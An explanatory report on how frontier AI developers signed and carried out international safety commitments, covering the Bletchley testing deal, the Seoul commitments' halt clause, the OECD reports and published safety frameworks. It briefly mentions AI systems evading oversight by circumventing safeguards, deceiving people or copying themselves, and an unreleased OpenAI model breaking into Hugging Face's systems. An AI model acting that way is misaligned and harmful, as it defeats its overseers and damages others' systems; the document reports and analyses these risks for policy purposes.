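# Frontier AI companies as signatories of international safety commitments

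## Why a few companies might sign safety agreements themselves

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. Only a few companies, most of them American, have the money and computing power to train such models. Researchers and governments fear that the models could help attackers break into computer networks or make biological weapons, or that the companies could lose control of them. Since 2023 these companies, known as frontier developers, have responded with public promises, some of them made at international summits. The best-known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

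States usually deal with cross-border dangers through agreements with each other. The argument for having companies sign instead is partly that there are few frontier developers. It holds only if a company's signature has some value, which depends a good deal on the legal form of the promise.

### Treaties, company commitments and laws

A treaty binds states under international law. Only its member states, or a court or other body they set up, can enforce it, and they enforce it against one another. A treaty on AI would therefore reach a firm such as OpenAI only through the government of the country where it is headquartered, which would have to use domestic law to make the firm comply.

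A company commitment is a signed public promise that courts can't enforce unless a law or contract gives it legal force. Journalists, customers, employees and governments can still embarrass a company that breaks its commitment.

A legislature can also give a company commitment legal effect by requiring the promised conduct or by accepting adherence to an agreed code as evidence that a company obeys the law. The regulator or court named in the law can then enforce it against any company within its jurisdiction.

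In these agreements, companies have repeatedly promised to let a government institute test new models before release. If the United States owed this to the United Kingdom by treaty, a refusal would be a dispute between the two governments. If only the company has promised, British officials can ask for the model and complain if they do not receive it. A British statute could let a regulator demand the model and keep it off the British market until the tests were finished. Drug regulators have this kind of power, and *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that testing AI models means little without it.

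The United Kingdom has so far only promised binding rules. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged them for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Labour won the election, but more than two years later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI (*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026). The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

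A state's signature does not always make a treaty either. The 28 governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit signed a declaration on AI risk, but it was non-binding, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (May 2024). At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still hoping for a global agreement, which he plans to pursue when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

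### How many frontier developers there are

The argument from small numbers was first made about regulation. Around 2023, British and American researchers noted that the computing power behind the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. They reasoned that governments could therefore regulate only a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Unless computing becomes cheaper at the same pace, each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, and fewer companies can pay for it. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology minister in 2024, said he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation.

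The same reasoning applies to promises. If the most severe risks come mainly from the most capable models, and five or ten companies train those models, then their signatures could cover most of the risk. Negotiators can get five or ten chief executives into one room, which they could not do with the thousands of firms that build products on top of the models. The leading firms were also already working together before any summit. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in 2023. Ritchie and colleagues note that critics of the regulatory version objected that it would centralise power, and an agreement that the leading firms write for themselves is open to the same complaint.

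The number of companies on the list in late 2026 depends on how close a company must be to the leading developers to count. In January, a member of the British Parliament asked ministers about early access to the newest frontier models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the question, which named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. All five have American owners, including London-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

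Chinese companies are close behind. Several of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Adding these two developers brings the list to at least seven companies in two countries. The Commons committee also said that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from firms in the United States and China.

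Seven is a rough count. AISI's comparison covers only cyber skills, and a model that leads in one field can trail in another. A stricter reading of "frontier" would shorten the list. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated network attack. AISI had not yet run that test on other companies' models, so the result does not show how far ahead OpenAI is.

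### Two conditions

Agreements signed by a few companies can cover most of the risk only if frontier AI development stays concentrated in those companies and they are free to keep their commitments. Recent evidence casts some doubt on both conditions.

Open-weight models are the main threat to a narrow frontier. Suppose all five American developers promised to withhold a dangerous capability and kept the promise. If the lag that AISI measured holds, anyone could still download a match for today's leading closed models, at least on cyber skills, between April and July 2027. The committee warned that open-weight models are difficult to control once released, and no later promise by their developers can recall the copies. On these figures, an agreement that left out the Chinese open-weight developers would delay the capability's spread by several months. Security teams could use that time to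 find and repair flaws in their systems, but the agreement would leave most of the risk unaddressed. The lag runs from one public release to another, so it excludes any time that a developer spends with a finished model before releasing it.

A firm may also want to keep a promise that someone more powerful, such as its government, opposes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relays reporting by Politico that, five months later, the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until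 American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. But a senior US official came close to confirming the request by defending it to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. The reports describe a request, not a legal order. A treaty between Washington and London would have bound the US government, whereas the companies' promises to the British placed no duty on it.

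Commercial rivalry can also stop a firm from keeping its word, and so can competition law, the rules that restrict agreements between rival firms.

### The first attempt: testing before release

Companies had offered the British government early access to their models before the first AI Safety Summit. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced at a London technology conference that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind would open new models to UK researchers (New Statesman, 2023). On 2 November, as the summit at Bletchley Park closed, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, under which like-minded governments and AI companies would test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had.

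Leaders of ten countries and the European Union took part in the testing agreement, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley declaration a day earlier, but neither its government nor any Chinese company is listed as a participant in the agreement.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) commits the companies to much less than the speech suggested. It is a statement by the summit's chair, in which the participants "recognised" the importance of working together on tests, "acknowledged" a set of principles and expressed a "shared ambition" to put them into practice. It does not oblige developers to hand over models, set a deadline or describe what access would involve. Developers remain responsible for devising and conducting their own safety tests. Governments accepted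 an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", and they planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe to do so.

Under that wording, the United States would oversee testing of American models and share what it learned. The statement preserves the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy the models, so it did not exclude Britain. Even so, the American position of September 2026 fits the 2023 text better than the British expectation of a first look does. The company executives were careful too. In the UK government's (2023) press release that day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both welcomed the new institute, but neither mentioned giving it a model.

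The published statement did not include the specific promise of access, and accounts of that promise differ. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made it before the summit, while Computer Weekly wrote that four developers made it during the summit. It is hard to hold a company to a promise when outsiders cannot establish its date or wording.

The first public check came in late April 2024, within six months of the agreement, when Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet given the UK's AI Security Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. The institute's own account was more favourable. It reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, and in a later post it referred to "several pre-deployment tests" since November 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could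 have started testing with one cooperative developer, or with early access to some models but not the newest. If Politico was right, though, most of the companies had not done what the prime minister had told the public they would do, and the agreement set no consequence for that.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that even when a company granted access, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and could not inspect its training data. A developer could also change the model after the tests, so that the public used a version the testers had not examined. If the tests went badly, the testers had no power to stop the release.

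Cooperation did grow after that. Officials said the institute tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). By October 2025 the total had passed 30, according to a minister's answer (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised how quickly the institute ran its tests once his company had given it a model. The totals do not give a rate of compliance, however, because the institute tests some models before release and others afterwards. When asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests.

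In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still receives leading models before launch, and in October the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. No law requires companies to take part, and in September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

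## What the companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and what later summits added

The testing agreement at Bletchley concerned what governments could do with a company's models. Six months later, the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where they persuaded companies to make promises about their own conduct. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, each company promised to assess how dangerous its models were, to decide in advance how much danger was too much, and to publish its method. The day after the companies' announcement, ministers issued a statement meant to fill in part of what the companies' text left open.

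### Who signed and who did not

The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists sixteen companies from six countries. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed the new names in an update to a British government web page.

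| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The list on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had not changed again by June 2026.

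The press release called the first sixteen signatories "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". The list covers most of the leading developers. All five of the American ones signed, Google DeepMind through its parent company, and so did Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three Chinese companies that publish capable open-weight models, have not signed.

The commitments may never require much of some signatories, because they apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company slightly behind the leaders can argue that its models fall outside this definition. On a strict reading, Zhipu's promise may not cover GLM-5.2, which trailed the leading closed models by several months in AISI's cyber tests. The commitments do not specify how close to the leaders a model must be, or who decides.

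Companies signed a second, much weaker document at the summit, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). It dates from 22 May and had fourteen signatories, with Cisco joining that August. Eight of the fourteen, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had also signed the Seoul commitments, while others, such as Adobe, Kakao and SK Telecom, signed only the pledge. It covers responsible development, support for small firms and fair access to AI, but sets no risk thresholds and includes no promise to stop development. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have signed a safety pledge at Seoul without having accepted any of the obligations below.

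### What the eight paragraphs require

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the companies' text. The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes": companies manage risks effectively (I to V), are accountable for doing so (VI), and are open with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

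In the introduction, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, the only deadline in the commitments. OpenAI had already adopted one, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as having people attack their models to find weaknesses and protecting unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft.

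Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its models throughout their life, looking at what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Under paragraph II, it sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without added safeguards, explains how it chose that threshold, gives examples, and monitors how close each model comes to it. Under paragraph III, it describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold.

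Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a company has set a threshold at enabling someone with no laboratory training to produce a deadly pathogen, and tests show that a new model can do this. The company may continue only if it judges that safeguards, such as a filter on biology questions, bring the remaining risk below the threshold. If none can, the halt clause applies, and the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

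In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to measure and reduce risk (V) and to assign people, responsibilities and money to it (VI). They also promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs (VII) and to explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII). A company that involves no outsiders could therefore meet paragraph VIII by stating that.

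### What an outsider can check

| Paragraph | An outsider can check | Only the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Any results that the company publishes | Whether it ran every test it should have |
| II. Thresholds | Whether thresholds exist, with reasons and examples | How close an unreleased model is to them |
| III. Mitigations | The description, and some safeguards on released models | Security around unreleased weights |
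| IV. Halt clause | Whether a written procedure exists | Whether a model crossed a threshold, and what the company then did |
| V. Investment | Very little | How much it spends, and on what |
| VI. Accountability | Whether the company names someone responsible | Whether that person can overrule a launch |
| VII. Transparency | What the company published | What it held back |
| VIII. Outsiders' part | The explanation, which the outsiders can confirm or dispute | Whether it acted on their advice |

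Paragraphs II, III, IV and VIII mainly require companies to write something down, so anyone with the published framework can check whether they have done it. Paragraphs I, V and VI concern work inside the company. Paragraph VII was meant to make that work public, but the company decides how much to report. A signatory could publish an excellent framework and then ignore it, and readers could not tell from the framework.

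The definitions at the end of the text give outsiders one useful standard, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework that promises action when a model becomes "too risky", without any test for that, clearly fails this standard. But the text does not assign anyone to make the assessment, and it creates no monitoring body, complaints procedure or penalty for companies that fall short.

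In the press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that regulation would "obviously have to" accompany it.

### Where the companies kept their discretion

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. It qualifies the commitments to assess risks before and during training, to consider evaluations, to take advice from home governments on thresholds, and to share confidential details with those governments. The text leaves each company to judge what is appropriate. In three of the four places, the phrase weakens a provision that would otherwise have given someone outside the company a say.

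The other use of the phrase affects when companies must assess risk. The text requires assessment without qualification only before deployment. It also does not define deployment, so a company that does not count use by its own staff as deployment could run a new model internally for months before the firm requirement applied.

The companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve" as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. This covers everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including the thresholds and, read literally, the halt clause. A company that expected its next model to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, explain publicly that the old level was too cautious, and release the model. The text sets no standard for the reasons and doesn't require notice before the release. On a stricter reading, the outcomes themselves stay fixed, so a company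 that no longer manages its risks "effectively" breaks its commitment whatever it publishes, but no one is responsible for deciding which reading applies.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, counted flexibility among the merits of the commitments. OpenAI's Anna Makanju was "particularly glad" that companies could refine their approaches alongside the science. They have a point, since methods for testing dangerous capabilities were young in 2024 and keeping a badly chosen threshold would not make a company safer. Publishing a change also lets critics challenge it. But this argument supports changing a threshold when the evidence changes, and the text would also let a company change one because a competitor was about to launch.

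Paragraph VII lets companies withhold two kinds of information. The first is anything that would increase risk, which is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. The second is commercially sensitive information, if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself weighs its commercial loss against the public's gain, and it may have the strongest motive to withhold information when its results are most alarming. It should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including its home government, though only as appropriate.

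### What the companies' text left to governments

The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The text mentions home governments in four places. Under the commitments, companies should consider the results of their home governments' evaluations, seek those governments' input on thresholds, align the thresholds with relevant international agreements the governments have joined, and share with them information too sensitive to publish. All four provisions use "should", while the companies' main promises use "will".

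South Korea is the home government of two signatories, but the United Kingdom, which organised the agreement, is the home government of none. British officials can therefore claim a role only as a trusted actor, an independent evaluator or one of the "other bodies" that a company's own government considers appropriate. So an American company that complied with the White House's reported September 2026 request to temporarily withhold new models from AISI would not have broken the Seoul commitments.

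The companies promised to align their thresholds with international agreements, but in May 2024 there was little to align with. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons but don't define how much help from an AI model in making them is too much. Governments would first have to agree on a limit, and at the same summit they announced that they would try.

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Unlike the companies' text, it describes severe risks. The ministers recognised that such risks could come from a model that gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also named models able to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying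 and adapting themselves without permission. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would establish the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

The ministers' own wording was weaker than the politicians' description of it, as with the testing agreement at Bletchley. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

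China, Zhipu's home country, took part in the ministers' discussions at Seoul but did not agree to their statement, unlike the home governments of the other fifteen original signatories of the company commitments. Even if the thresholds had been finished, Zhipu, and later MiniMax and 01.AI, would therefore have had no agreement by their own government to align with.

### Paris: no shared thresholds

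By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had moved on to other subjects. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describe the summit's final statement as focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusivity. Fifty-seven states endorsed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. British officials wanted more on global governance and on the national security effects of AI. In his speech at the summit, US vice president JD Vance urged attention to AI's opportunities and criticised heavy European regulation.

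The results of the Paris summit that Singh and colleagues describe do not include shared thresholds, and neither do those of the New Delhi summit a year later. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but publicly the promise seems to have lapsed at its deadline. This may be partly because the British and American governments had both changed since Seoul. Ministers had also announced only an ambition, so no government had to explain missing it.

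The lack of common thresholds weakened the companies' commitments too. Each signatory sets its own, so two companies with equally capable models can reach opposite conclusions about whether they may release them. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, had warned at Seoul that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that safety at one company also protected everyone else. Common thresholds would have given home governments, and not only the companies, some influence over where the limits were set.

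### The G7 code of conduct and its reports

The Paris summit gave companies one new instrument, a reporting system for a voluntary code of conduct that predates the Seoul commitments. The G7 group of large democracies, then chaired by Japan, produced the code in 2023 through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. It recommends eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is more specific about severe risks than the Seoul commitments. Under it, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that could copy themselves.

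The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened the reporting system for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct on 7 February 2025, the day the four new signatories joined the Seoul list. Companies answer a questionnaire on topics including risk identification, information security, governance and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD then publishes the answers. Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists them all. The first deadline was 15 April 2025.

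Most of the thirteen reported within days of the deadline, but Amazon's report is dated 31 October, six months late. The OECD had published 25 reports by the end of 2025 and another 35 by 19 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. No report appears under the name of Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. More than fifty organisations, including Mistral AI, pledged to use a revised questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) launched in May 2026 and asked them to complete by 1 September. Mistral AI had not reported by 19 November.

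The larger total is weak evidence about frontier AI. The revised version is meant to attract small and medium-sized firms and has separate questions for companies that only use AI models. As a result, most of the new reports come from organisations that will never train a frontier model, such as a South Korean preparatory school that has reported twice.

The reports let outsiders compare companies' claims by year and by question, which the Seoul commitments did not provide for. They cannot show whether the claims are true. The OECD warns that it does not review or verify submissions, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. In September 2025 it published an analysis of the first reports. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the analysis found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated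 ways to evaluate their models, a finding that rests on the companies' own answers.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The new name reflected a shift from the dangers of the most capable models to the spread of AI in poorer countries. About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Singh and colleagues point out that the declaration does not contain the word "safety", though Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that it calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational. The United States was able to support the text partly because it is voluntary. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the US "totally" rejected global governance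 of AI.

The companies made their own promises on 19 February in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the eleven is Chinese, and xAI is not among them. The seven non-Indian companies had all signed at Seoul.

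The companies committed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also committed to improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries. Neither commitment mentions severe risks, thresholds or stopping. The stated purpose of the second is to make the models reliable and useful for more people, though it could also help a little with safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili.

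In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors. None of it reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell saw it as a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and he wanted them to lead to binding agreements between governments.

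The New Delhi promise on usage data is easier to check than most of the Seoul promises. The Asia Group reports that the information is due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, and that companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's. By then anyone will be able to see which signatories have published it.

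## Which companies published the safety frameworks they promised

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published their promised safety frameworks by March 2025. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. The other eight companies had published nothing that qualifies when researchers last checked, between December 2025 and June 2026.

### The publication record

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a public list of them. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a framework and six with nothing. METR did not count documents from the remaining two, IBM and Samsung, as frameworks for severe risks. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had written a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

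The six signatories that had published no framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The early 2026 update of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June, found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

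| Signatory | First published | By the Paris summit? | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Yes | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| Google (DeepMind) | By August 2024 | Yes | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Magic | By September 2024 | Yes | No update by December 2025 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | No update by December 2025 |
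| Amazon | Around 8 February 2025 | Probably | No update by December 2025 |
| G42 | Around 8 February 2025 | Probably | No update by December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Around 8 February 2025 | Probably | No update by December 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only | Final version, August 2025 |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Unclear | No update by December 2025 |
| Naver | By March 2025 | Unclear | No update by December 2025 |
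| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Probably not | No update by December 2025 |
| IBM | Never | No | Summary of general AI governance only |
| Samsung | Never | No | On-device AI framework only |
| Zhipu AI | Never | No | None by June 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Never | No | No full framework by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | Never | No | None by early 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Never | No | None by early 2026 |
| MiniMax | Never | No | None by early 2026 |
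| Technology Innovation Institute | Never | No | None by early 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Anthropic in September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind had one by August 2024, when METR first compared the three. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) put the total at four, with thirteen of the sixteen Seoul signatories still to publish. Only three signatories had therefore published, so the fourth framework must have come from a company that had not signed, almost certainly Magic. Eight more appeared over the next six months, and METR (2025) listed all twelve in March.

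It is harder to establish who met the deadline. Meta's framework is dated 3 February, a week before the summit. An entry that METR dated 8 February names Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI, although METR may have added names later. NVIDIA was probably late. An older copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has the other eleven frameworks, including xAI's February draft, but lists NVIDIA as having none.

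The deadline probably helped, since companies published four frameworks in the year to September 2024 and eight in the following six months. Some may have published anyway, because European rules on AI were also approaching. Nine of the eleven American signatories kept the promise, including all five leading developers. Of the nine from other countries, only Cohere, G42 and Naver did. None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework, nor has Mistral, the only European signatory.

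Most frameworks have changed little since. By December 2025 METR had recorded updates from only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, five of them between February and July 2026. METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 19 November. The Future of Life Institute reports that these four companies and Meta had published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have newer versions than their 2025 ones.

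In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the framework's threshold for Critical, the higher of its two levels, in cyberattack skills. Stelling and colleagues had already found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for the lower level, High, but not for Critical.

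OpenAI and Anthropic also publish separate documents to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is not a tracked category under the Preparedness Framework.

### What the frameworks contain

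In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), researchers checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
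| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Every company kept the right to update its framework, but fewer accepted terms that could stop a project. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI match the halt clause by setting conditions for halting both development and deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that four of these six have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development. This is a serious gap, because thieves can steal a dangerous model, or the model can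 misbehave inside the company, before its release.

A framework without capability thresholds can still rank risks. NVIDIA, for example, multiplies scores for a hazard's likelihood, severity and observability. But the result depends on the company's own estimates, whereas outsiders can test a model for the specific ability that a capability threshold describes.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. All except Cohere cover biological or chemical weapons, and most cover cyberattacks. Meta and G42 cover only these risks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Cohere's framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere left out models that act or copy themselves without human control because,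 it said, studies of this risk lacked mature methods. METR counts Cohere's framework, but a stricter judge could exclude it as a document on other subjects, as METR did with IBM's, and put the total at eleven.

Companies can measure the same danger against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's critical threshold, at which it promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk, applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta has described. If a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, an equally capable OpenAI model would still cross the High threshold, but an equally capable Meta model may not cross the critical one, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

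### Scoring the promises

METR's table shows whether a framework mentions an element, but not how firmly the company commits to it. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure that commitment by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. The criteria come from a proposal by some of the same researchers, which adapted to AI the risk management practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

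A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covers the point. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed all 780. The team published its reasons for each score so that companies and critics can challenge them.

One criterion is whether the company defines, at least in words, the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. Meta scored 75 per cent because it named catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave a figure for misuse of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but scored only 50 per cent because it set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10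 per cent. Its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it did not define, and it said its thresholds for misaligned models were too exploratory for it to set any limit.

A related criterion requires the company to combine the size of the harm with its probability. A company could meet it by stating, for example, that it accepts less than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not say what chance of this it would accept. Without a stated limit on probability, outsiders may learn that a company took too much risk only after the harm has happened.

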